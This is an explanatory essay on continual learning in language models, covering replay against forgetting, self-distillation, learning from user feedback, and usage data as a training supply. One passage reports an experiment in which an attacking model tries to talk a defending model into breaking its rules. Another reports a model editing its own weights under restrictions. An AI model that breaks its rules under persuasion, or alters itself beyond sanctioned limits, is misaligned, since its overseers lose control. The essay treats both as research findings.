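Some researchers think that this kind of learning will be enough. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sets out their case before arguing against it. They argue that models need far more training examples than people do, but a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations. After training, the model's ability to learn within a conversation is what matters, and this keeps improving. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If the context could hold six months of work, the model could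 learn the job without changing its weights.

Dario Amodei defended part of this case in an interview with Patel. He said that trained models given a million tokens of context are "very good at learning and adapting within that context", and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is inference, the work of running the model.

By Brysbaert and colleagues' estimate, someone who learns only from conversation takes in about 7 million tokens every six months, just seven times the context Amodei mentioned. Agents get through text much faster. The terminal sessions that Zhang and colleagues recorded averaged about 14,200 tokens, so a million tokens would hold only about 70 of them.

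Cost is the most concrete objection. Suppose an agent rereads its whole history before each new task. With n tasks of t tokens each, it reads about

t · n² / 2

tokens in total. For 1,000 terminal sessions that is 7.1 billion tokens, 500 times as many as the sessions themselves contain. Providers can avoid much of the repeated computation by saving the intermediate results for text the model has already read, known as the KV cache. But the cache grows with every token, and Patel argues that it can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users.

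He also argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere, while a context preserves details word for word. Distilled notes partly address this. They take up little space, and the trick with the rock shows that a short note can record a reusable skill. But the agent has to decide what matters when it writes the note, sometimes after a single failure, and later agents may follow a wrong rule without seeing the evidence behind it. Notes can also transfer poorly, as the first round of the bank experiment showed. The best approach so far may be to keep both the rules and the episodes they came from, linked together, as Li and colleagues suggest.

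On present evidence, notes work well for facts about a particular place that come up repeatedly, such as a company's procedures or how to climb a certain hill. It is much less certain that notes could make a model a good lawyer. None of these tests lasted longer than 30 hours, so they are little evidence of how well notes would work over six months.

### What this means for model size

An agent that keeps notes can learn things that were never in its pretraining data without needing a larger network to store them. The notes are stored on disk rather than in the model's parameters, and a million notes of 100 tokens each would fill about 400 megabytes.

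A larger model might still make better use of the same notes. Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 percentage points from corrections, while Mistral Large gained 10.6. But in AgentStream, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more than Opus 4.7, which scored higher without notes. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of size and better training.

Doubling the size of a dense model doubles the compute it needs each time it rereads its notes, so developers have a reason to use a smaller model for an agent that depends on a long history. Experience would justify a larger model only if developers trained the weights on that experience.

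## 2025 and 2026: learning written into the weights after release

If a developer trains a lesson into the weights once, the agent no longer has to load it from notes for every task, but the training may make the model forget something else.

### Does a larger model forget less?

Early studies of large pretrained networks reached different conclusions about whether larger networks forget more. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger networks forgot less when they learned a new task, and that more pretraining data also reduced forgetting. In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues trained language models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on one task after another, and the larger ones forgot more. These results may not conflict, because a larger model usually starts with higher scores, which can then fall further.

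In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes to the same pretraining loss, then taught them something new. The larger models forgot less.

Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in a model's predictions on old text, so they penalize that change directly. Training minimizes

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the new material, L_replay measures how far the predictions on old text have moved, and λ sets how much that movement counts. Their main measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

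KL = Σ p_old · log₂(p_old / p_new)

which sums over every possible next token. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the old model gave "Paris" a probability of 90% and everything else 10%, and the updated model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. It would be 0 if nothing had changed.

This is a form of replay, and it normally requires the old data, which most developers keep private. Marek and colleagues have the model generate substitute data. Before the new training, they freeze a copy of the model, give it only the marker that begins a document, and let it generate text from there. Meta's small chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced text that looked like its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code.

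In the simplest test, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition, one after another. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill, but the model kept all four when examples it had written itself were mixed into the training data. In a larger test, a model with 205 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replaying the model's own text protected its old abilities as well as replaying real text did. LoRA, which trains small added layers and has a reputation for limiting forgetting, learned less than ordinary training and forgot more.

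The chat model gave similar results when Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with about 200,000 examples. Ordinary training lowered its scores on three tests of general knowledge, and the KL penalty prevented nearly all of the drop. Replay that trained the model to predict ordinary text from another developer's collection made it forget more than no replay did, possibly because that text was also new to it.

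### Room for new knowledge

Replay works less well when a network has little capacity left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 2 to 4 gigabytes. A model trained on a lot of text for its size gets close to this limit and has to overwrite old knowledge to store anything new.

They tested this with small models pretrained on a mixture of English and Spanish. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, and another, with 6 million parameters, on about 17,000. When they trained both on more Spanish, the first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and λ only determined how much it lost in one language for a gain in the other.

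Overtraining a small model therefore leaves it less room for later updates, so a developer who planned to update a model for years might prefer a larger one trained on fewer tokens per parameter. But nobody knows how much room current models have left. LLaMA-3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, lies between the two ratios in this comparison. In these experiments, replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

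Smaller training steps also reduce forgetting, but halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use large steps and still keep most of the old abilities. In nearly all their experiments, they taught a single new task to a model with fewer than 50 million parameters, so the results don't show what happens after many updates to a large model.

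### Fifteen tasks in a row

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, trained language models on up to 15 tasks in sequence. They kept 2% of each task's training examples for replay, or about 20 out of 1,000. The table shows the average score of a 600-million-parameter model on all 15 tasks after it trained on the last one.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task in turn, no protection | 36.0 |
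| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 |
| Old examples mixed into new training | 65.1 |
| FOREVER | 69.4 |
| All tasks together | 77.8 |

FOREVER adjusts when replay happens. People remember material better if they review it at growing intervals, such as after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. Feng and colleagues define a model's "day" as the total change in its trainable weights over the first 24 training steps. The system replays old examples when the weights have changed by one day, then two, then four, and so on. During replay, it also pulls the weights back toward their values at the end of the previous task, and pulls harder when they have been changing quickly.

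Replaying old examples alone raised the score by 29 points, and the schedule added only about 4 more. FOREVER also did better than rival methods with models of up to 13 billion parameters. But even with replay, the small model scored 8 points below one trained on all the tasks together, and the gap could widen over a longer sequence of tasks.

In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the interference. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to summarize text and then to complete code, and estimated which parameters contributed most to each skill. The most important parameters were largely different when separate copies of the model learned one task each, but overlapped much more when one model learned both in sequence. Ordinary training therefore seems to reuse the same parameters even when others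 are available. Their method makes smaller updates to the parameters that matter most for old tasks, much as EWC does, and they report less forgetting than with existing methods.

### A model that writes its own study notes

Training a model on a new document does surprisingly little to help it answer questions about the document. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, or SEAL, address this by teaching a model to write its own training material. One round goes as follows:

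1. The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications. It does this five times.
2. The system makes a temporary copy for each list and trains the copy on it, using LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The list that gave the best result becomes an example for training the original model, so it learns to write more useful lists.

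The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the text, after learning one passage and after learning 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
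| SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After the extra training, a small model wrote notes that were slightly more useful to it than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The method needs questions with known answers for every passage, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too. It is also slow, because testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds. A batch of 50 passages with five lists each takes two to three hours if the tests run one at a time.

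Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, where a model with 1 billion parameters chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20% (8 of 40 attempts) to 72.5% (29 of 40). The test used eight puzzles that the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

They also updated the model on one passage after another, without any protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse.

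Zweiger and colleagues see SEAL as a response to the coming shortage of text, but its notes contain only what was in the passage and what the model could infer from it. SEAL could help a model learn more from each document, though information that no document contains would have to come from experience.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than imitation. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on its own successful attempts kept more of its old abilities than one trained on worked examples, even when both became equally good at the new task. They found that forgetting depended on how much training changed the model's behavior.

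A simple case shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both kinds of correct answer, and ideally it would raise them in proportion, to 97% and 3%. That would move the model 1.7 bits, measured by KL divergence, this time averaged over the new model's answers. If the worked examples all use the unfamiliar style, imitation pushes that style toward 100%, which would be a move of 6.6 bits. Both methods lead the model to answer correctly, but imitation also replaces its usual style.

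After release, each customer's request happens only once, which rules out GRPO. Self-distillation, a method Jonas Hübotter and colleagues described in 2026, can learn from a single attempt. The model makes an attempt and receives feedback in words, such as an error message. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt, this time with the feedback in its input. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 10%, training makes that token less likely in future. Each token gets its own signal, which is far more informative than one score for the whole attempt.

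Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that applies such methods while a model is in use:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters handles each conversation once, and a program scores the result.
2. The system saves the conversation in a store of recent experience.
3. A second graphics processor trains a LoRA layer on random samples from the store while the first keeps serving users.
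4. The system loads the new layer into the running model and discards old conversations.

Reusing saved conversations lets the model learn more from each one, but a slightly older version of the model wrote them. The training therefore compares each response's current probability with its probability when it was written, and limits how much the response can gain once the two differ too much. In tests with one algorithm, the model did better when each conversation remained available for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

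The defending model had to keep following complicated rules while an attacking model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The 100 scenarios came in five groups of 20. The table gives the percentage of attacks the defender resisted.

| Method | Scenarios not yet seen | All scenarios at the end | Loss on earlier groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2 | – |
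| Past examples in the context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

Self-distillation did much better than PPO and REINFORCE++, which learn from a single score for each attempt. The figures for all scenarios include ones that the model had trained on, so the figures for unseen scenarios are a fairer measure of learning. In-context learning was a weak baseline, since it ended below the model that didn't adapt at all. The scenarios were all of one kind, so the loss on earlier groups measures how well the model kept this skill, not whether the training harmed other skills such as arithmetic or French.

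### Updating part of the network

Another approach limits how many weights an update can change. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues used a language model that contains a large table of memory slots, of which each token reads only a few. To teach the model a new fact, their method trains only the slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. They taught models a set of new facts and then retested them on general questions. Ordinary training lowered the score on those questions by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and training only the selected slots by 11%. The models learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. The result suggests that sparse storage could protect old facts, but it is weaker evidence about skills, which may not have slots of their own.

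Google has worked on networks whose parts learn at different speeds. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger frozen model. The module updates its own weights during use when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends the idea to a series of components. Those that change with almost every input can capture what is happening now, while those that change only occasionally keep what stays useful. This resembles the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. Google described its test model, Hope, as a proof of concept, so the design has yet to be shown to work in a large model over a long period of use.

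### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, provides the clearest example of a commercial model that learns from use. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. In September 2025 the company explained how it turns these choices into rewards. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is

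0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor's algorithm needs data from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each version before it can train the next. Cursor said releasing a version and collecting enough data took one and a half to two hours, which was possible because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

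In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, with new versions as often as every five hours. The gains were smaller. In trials with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor made these measurements itself, and both are indirect, since a programmer may accept code that fails a month later. Still, the results show that frequent updates from live feedback can work in a large product. Code completion suits the method especially well because feedback arrives within seconds and a bad suggestion does little harm.

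Few tasks produce millions of quick judgments a day, so researchers have also tried having models learn from a handful of detailed corrections. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, had 30 people each complete 20 writing or visual design tasks with an agent built on a 35-billion-parameter model. The agent kept written notes on some participants' preferences, updated its weights after every task for others, and didn't adapt for the rest.

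The system updates the weights by comparing the agent's first draft with the version the person accepted. It condenses the later steps into a single attempt and trains the model to prefer that attempt over the first draft, so that next time it might produce the accepted version without help. Another model turns the person's corrections into a checklist, and the agent's score is the share of items its first draft satisfies.

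First drafts improved by 4.5–20.9% with weight updates and by 4.5–12.9% with notes. On additional tasks, the gains were 4.8–5.2% with weight updates and 3.2–6.6% with notes, so updating the weights had no clear advantage over keeping notes. Only five people tested each method in each field. The adapted agents also did up to 8.8% better on other people's tasks. This supports the idea that one person's corrections can teach a model something useful to others, which would matter to a company that wanted to combine the experience of many users.

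Leading general-purpose models don't seem to learn this way yet. According to Transformer, telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a frontier general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as people use it. Developers do use records of past conversations to train later versions.

### A model that edits its own weights

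All the methods above still rely on a training algorithm to adjust the weights. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, SEAL lets the model choose only the training data and settings, and a fixed procedure does the rest. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November, removed that procedure. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to improve itself by writing code. A session went as follows:

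1. The model receives its results on 256 practice mathematics problems, including how many answers ran out of tokens.
2. It writes Python code to inspect and change a copy of its weights. The system blocks any code that would train the model in the usual way.
3. It can run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and original weights on the same problems.
4. The system tests the chosen edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

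Fan and colleagues then tested the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2% of the answers right.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Change on new problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one constant in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Changed the output of the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
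| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the test | +0.2 | – |
| 8 | Raised the same constant in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

Fan and colleagues write that the model's accuracy "only rises" over these sessions. This is misleading, because every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. They plot the accuracy of the latest submitted edit, and three unrelated results would appear in rising order one time in six by chance. The test on reserved problems also predicted the final results poorly. It gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, though session 8's edit was far better, and it ranked session 2 above both.

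The improvement seems to come mainly from finishing answers. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. In an earlier session with a lower token limit, 80.5% of its answers ran out, and 96% of those it finished were correct. A small change that helps a model stop can therefore raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. That earlier session produced an edit that removed 5% of one direction from the output of a single layer,

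W ← W − 0.05 · u·uᵀ·W

where W is a matrix of weights and u is the direction that distinguished finished answers from unfinished ones. It raised accuracy on the new problems by 1.1 points.

In a second task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which cut the model's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values in a copy of itself were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one, found a matrix where the largest was 1,397 times larger, and capped the extreme values. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%. On six sets of image problems that no session had used, it rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% before the damage. The model had also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and applying only its change to the damaged one would have brought accuracy back to 55.0%. The repair shows diagnostic skill,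 but damage this extreme is much easier to find than a wrong fact spread across thousands of weights.

Fan and colleagues claim that the ability emerges with scale. Three smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model made edits that broke it and then withdrew them, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But each had only one session on its own weights, while the largest model had 12, including two under an earlier version of the rules. Eight of those 12 sessions ended without a submitted edit. The results suggest that scale matters, but more sessions with the smaller models could weaken the pattern.

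Researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model that tended to repeat itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports that the smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself, which fits the view that such edits mostly fix one kind of fault. By the end of November, the month of the preprint, the newspaper had found no independent replication.

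### What nobody has shown yet

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. The published experiments are still far from that. The table shows how large the models were and how many things they learned in sequence.

| Study | Largest model | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | about 1 billion parameters | 4 tasks, with a model of 2 million |
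| Feng and colleagues | 13 billion | 15 tasks |
| Fallah and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 scenarios of one kind |
| Wang and colleagues | 35 billion | 20 tasks with one person |
| Fan and colleagues | 27 billion | single edits, each from the original weights |

Cursor may well have made longer sequences of updates than any of these, since a two-hour cycle would allow 12 a day. But a model that only completes code has fewer other skills to lose, and the company's descriptions don't cover how well the model kept its old abilities over many updates or how often Cursor reverted to an earlier one.

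Small networks can learn hundreds of tasks before they start to lose plasticity, so 15 or 20 updates are probably too few to reveal the problem. In a convincing test, the developer would update a frontier-size model every week for a year or more without its original training data. They would retest its old abilities throughout and check whether it still learned new material as quickly as a model trained from scratch. Self-written replay is a promising way to do without the old data, but the generated text could slowly drift from the original as the model repeatedly learns from its own output, and an experiment with only four tasks can't rule that out.

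## How much data use could supply, and what model size it could support

The published experiments on updating a model after release used at most a few hundred thousand examples. Commercial models handle far more than that every minute. If developers could train on records of that use, the supply of public text might no longer limit how large a model is worth training.

### Tokens processed each month

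Google publishes the largest counts. Pichai (2026), in *Google I/O 2026*, said the company's products together processed over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May, up from 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, so Google's models process that many about every three days.

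A newer figure covers only Google's API, which lets other companies' software use Google's models. The API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month. In May, when the rate was 19 billion a minute, the API accounted for about a quarter of Google's total.

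Figures from other companies are older or cover only part of their business. An investor's blog post, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (2025), collects some of them. For OpenAI, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month* (Sunil, 2026) gives a figure for only one customer.

| Source of the tokens | Date | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | over 3,200 trillion |
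| Google, API only | October 2026 | about 1,400 trillion |
| Google, employees' coding tools | May 2026 | over 90 trillion |
| Together.ai, which hosts open models | September 2025 | about 60 trillion |
| Microsoft's Foundry service, record month | 2025 | 50 trillion |
| OpenAI, largest single user | June 2026 | 0.1 trillion |

Someone who read for 16 hours a day until the age of 60 would read about 8 billion tokens. OpenAI's largest user consumes more than twelve times that many each month. People did not write most of that text and will never read it.

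### How much of it is new

A processed token is useful as training data only if the developer may train on it and the model couldn't already have predicted it:

new data = tokens processed × share the developer may use × share that is new to the model

The last share is small. Much of the volume is the model's own output, including long reasoning that the user never sees. In 2025, Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* therefore treats such totals as a measure of computing effort more than of use. It also reports that growth had slowed by October 2025. The total has since more than doubled.

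Much of the rest is input that the model has already read, because an agent has to process its earlier steps again each time it takes a new one. The terminal sessions that Zhang and colleagues recorded averaged 14,200 tokens, of which about 6,400 came from the terminal. If such a session has 20 equal steps and the agent rereads everything at each one, the model processes about 149,000 tokens. The terminal's output, counted once, is 4% of that.

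Prices reflect how cheap this rereading is. 黄 (2026) reports in *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* that Google charges $2 per million tokens of fresh input to Gemini 4 Carbon and as little as $0.10 for saved input. Providers' published totals are hard to compare because they may or may not include saved input.

Some of the input in a session isn't new to the model. When a model answers a search query, it reads web pages that already belong to the public stock of data.

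The text that people type is a tiny part of the tokens that AI services process. Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users. If each typed 1,000 tokens a month, or about 800 words, they would write 1 trillion tokens, which is 0.03% of what Google processes in a month. A year of this would add 12 trillion tokens, or 4% of the stock of public text. Use could supply much more only if the new data came from the documents people upload and from what agents see when they act.

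### Three estimates

The table applies the formula to one year at Google's May volume, or 38.4 quadrillion tokens.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the developer may use | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Share that is new to the model | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| New data in a year (tokens) | 1.2 trillion | 38 trillion | 770 trillion |
| Relative to the stock of public text | 0.4% | 13% | 2.6 times |
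| Parameters at 20 tokens each | 58 billion | 1.9 trillion | 38 trillion |

In the low case, the developer trains only on its own employees' work. Google's internal coding tools processed over 3 trillion tokens a day in May, a little under 3% of the company's daily total, and Pichai says feedback from this use helped improve the Gemini 3.5 models. The high case assumes that half of all use is available for training, and that each token an agent sees for the first time is worth as much as a token of human text. The middle case is a guess between the two.

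The high case yields over 600 times as much data as the low one, so permission and novelty matter much more than volume. Even if use quadrupled in a year, as it did on Google's API, the low case would supply under 2% of the public stock. The share of the data that is new would probably also fall, since longer sessions and longer reasoning account for part of the growth.

Smaller companies have much less usage data. With the middle shares, Together.ai's 2 trillion tokens a day would yield about 0.7 trillion new tokens a year, enough to train a model with 37 billion parameters. Only a few developers could hope to get as much data from use as the public web provides.

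### Why 20 tokens per parameter may be the wrong rate

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on text by a huge number of writers. Records of use are much more repetitive, because thousands of people ask a model to fix the same kinds of bugs and write the same kinds of letters.

In at least one case, game-playing agents needed far more data per parameter than language models do. At 10¹⁸ operations, the best Craftax network that Zheng and colleagues found saw 38 billion frames and used 27 million operations on each. If training took six operations per parameter for each frame, roughly as it does for each token in language models, this network had about 4.5 million parameters and saw some 8,400 frames per parameter. At that rate, the middle case would support about 4.5 billion parameters instead of 1.9 trillion. A frame isn't a token, and the ratio of frames to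 parameters changes with the amount of compute, so this only shows how far off the conversion from data to model size could be.

Learning only from whether each session succeeded would support a model of similar size. Google's yearly volume would amount to about 260 billion sessions like the one above, and each success or failure would provide at most one bit of information. At 3 bits per token of text, that is equivalent to 86 billion tokens, enough for about 4 billion parameters, even if every customer agreed.

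The conversion could also be too pessimistic. DeepSeek's results in mathematics showed that experience aimed at one skill can be worth far more than the same amount of general text. Hilton and colleagues' results suggest that larger networks are worthwhile when each step of experience is expensive, because they learn more from each step. Nobody has measured the best size for a language model trained on records of its own use, so the parameter counts in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

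### Merging what many copies learn

People can learn from each other's experience only slowly, through speech, writing or imitation. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each on a different task, and then train a single set of weights on everything the copies recorded. By the next day, every copy could have learned from the experience of all the others.

How well merging works depends on when it happens. Suppose two copies of the two-weight model start at (0, 0). One trains only on task A, with inputs (1, 1) and target 1, and the other only on task B, with inputs (1, 0) and target 0. If each trains until it has solved its task, the first ends at (0.5, 0.5) and the second stays at (0, 0). Averaging the two gives (0.25, 0.25), which outputs 0.5 on task A and 0.25 on task B, so the merged model solves neither.

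If the copies average their changes after every small step, the result is the same as training on both tasks together, and the weights end at (0, 1), which solves both. Pooling the records and training on a shuffled mixture has the same effect. Copies that can't pool their records can start again from the merged weights and repeat the process. In this example that also approaches (0, 1), but after the second round the weights have only reached (0.25, 0.375).

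Some lessons conflict however the developer merges them. One shop may want an agent to approve refunds under $500 immediately, while another wants a manager to see every refund. A model trained on both without being told which shop it is working for will learn a mixture that suits neither. The developer can include the shop's identity in the input, or keep each shop's rules in notes or a small added layer and merge only what applies everywhere. Separating shop-specific lessons from general ones is hard to automate, but the writing and design experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since one person's corrections helped with other people's tasks.

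More copies also bring diminishing returns. If a thousand copies make the same mistake on the same day, the developer learns about one mistake. A thousand copies that each work for one day provide only first-day experience, while an employee who works the same number of days over four years sees the results of decisions made in the first month.

### The data that laboratories discard

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. He says that 30–50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users and does almost nothing to improve those models. Yet use is the only way for a developer to learn what goes on inside its customers' organizations, what they want a model for, and what mistakes it makes in real work. He compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case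 studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

The argument is right about where the information is, but "throwing away" overstates the waste. Cursor trains on its users' choices within hours, Google uses feedback from its own staff, and developers use past conversations to train later versions. Serving users also brings in money that funds the research.

A harder problem is that the developer often doesn't see the results of using the model's output. A law firm's software might send a model the details of a deal and get back a draft contract. If the contract is disputed two years later, the firm's files will show whether it held up, if anyone recorded it. Cursor's method works because the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion inside Cursor's own product. For most other work, the customer would have to report the outcome, and has little reason to.

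### Privacy, contracts and consent

Legal obstacles and ownership by competing companies keep private messages out of the stock of public text, and they also limit training on records of use. Google and OpenAI, for example, can't train on what people ask each other's chatbots.

Businesses often buy access to a model on the condition that the developer won't train on their data. They have good reason, because a language model can memorize passages from its training data and repeat them, possibly to a competitor. Even a willing customer can't always give permission for everything in a record. An assistant that manages someone's email reads messages from hundreds of people who never agreed to have them used for training. A customer who changes their mind can ask the developer to delete the stored record, but the developer has no simple way to remove what the model learned from it.

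Developers could let each customer train a copy of the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the weights. The raw records would stay with the customer, but the changes can still reveal something about them, and merging the changes works less well than training on pooled data.

The formula above multiplies the two shares as if they were independent, but they probably aren't. Hospitals, banks and law firms have the records a model would learn most from, because so little of their work is public, but they are also the most likely to refuse to share them. The people who agree may mostly use a model for homework and recipes. If so, all three estimates are too high.

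A developer can most easily get permission to use records from its own staff. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At ITPro's average market price for September 2026, 99 cents per million tokens, $600 buys around 600 million tokens. Records like these include expert corrections and face few legal obstacles, but they are mostly about programming and AI research and would teach a model little about nursing or property law.

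### Waiting for results

Some experience is scarce because feedback takes a long time. Running more copies of a model then produces more results in each round but doesn't speed up the rounds. Cursor's two-hour cycle for its Tab model allows over 4,000 rounds a year, while an agent whose results take six months gets two. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed 10,400 training steps, each starting from the model that the previous step had improved. At six months a step, that training would take 5,200 years regardless of the number of copies, so a model learning from slow outcomes would have to learn far more from each one.

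One-off events such as elections are worse, since a thousand copies of a model advising the same campaign would still get only one result.

Mistakes can also be too dangerous to learn from. Trying an unusual code suggestion wastes a second of a programmer's time, but trying an unusual drug dose could kill someone. Developers will therefore restrict agents in dangerous jobs to cautious, well-understood actions, so the records will contain little evidence about other actions, including any that might have worked better.

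Silver and Sutton see a benefit in this slowness. Even a new drug designed with AI's help still needs trials in patients, which can't be finished overnight. They suggest that such delays may act as "a natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself.

Simulation and parallel work could reduce the delay caused by slow real-world feedback. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with learned models of the world and to run simulations of new materials. Suppose a company has four candidate drugs and each trial takes 18 months. Testing them one after another takes six years, and testing them all at once takes 18 months. A good simulator might rule out three of them beforehand and save the cost of their trials. But the remaining drug would still need an 18-month trial, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts how patients will do. The simulator also needs real results to correct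 its errors, and those arrive only as fast as trials produce them.

Waiting for experiments slows AI research much less than drug development, because most AI experiments run on computers. A researcher can test a change to a training method on a small model in hours. Even large training runs are getting shorter, and Pichai claims that Google's latest training chips can cut them from months to weeks. Drug trials are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI could improve itself, which depends more on the supply of chips.

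### Which limit comes first

Raw tokens are not the limit, since Google alone processes ten times the public stock in a month. For a model that would handle most of a large company's traffic, the first limit is probably the cost of running it. Answering takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of the cost of training, because training also has to pass error signals back through the network. If Google ran its 3.2 quadrillion monthly tokens through a dense model of 15 trillion parameters, the size that suits the public stock, it would need

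2 × 15 trillion × 3.2 quadrillion ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁸

operations a month, or 3.5 times the 2.7 × 10²⁸ needed to train the model once. Reusing saved input would help a lot. If 90% of the tokens were saved input and cost a twentieth as much to process, as Google's prices suggest, the monthly figure would fall to about 1.4 × 10²⁸. Two months of use would still cost more than the training. A mixture of experts would lower both costs.

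Google is already short of capacity for its existing models. In *Sundar Pichai*, an October 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Pichai said the company was "capacity constrained" in serving Gemini 4 Argon and that its cloud business was giving up revenue to free chips for frontier research.

A developer can avoid part of the running cost by training a large model, serving it sparingly and training smaller models on its outputs. Google seems to want both large and small models. In July Pichai said that the next generation of frontier models requires "much larger base models", while customers were showing strong demand for the cheaper Flash series (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*). Google was therefore planning larger models before anyone had shown that learning from experience could justify them.

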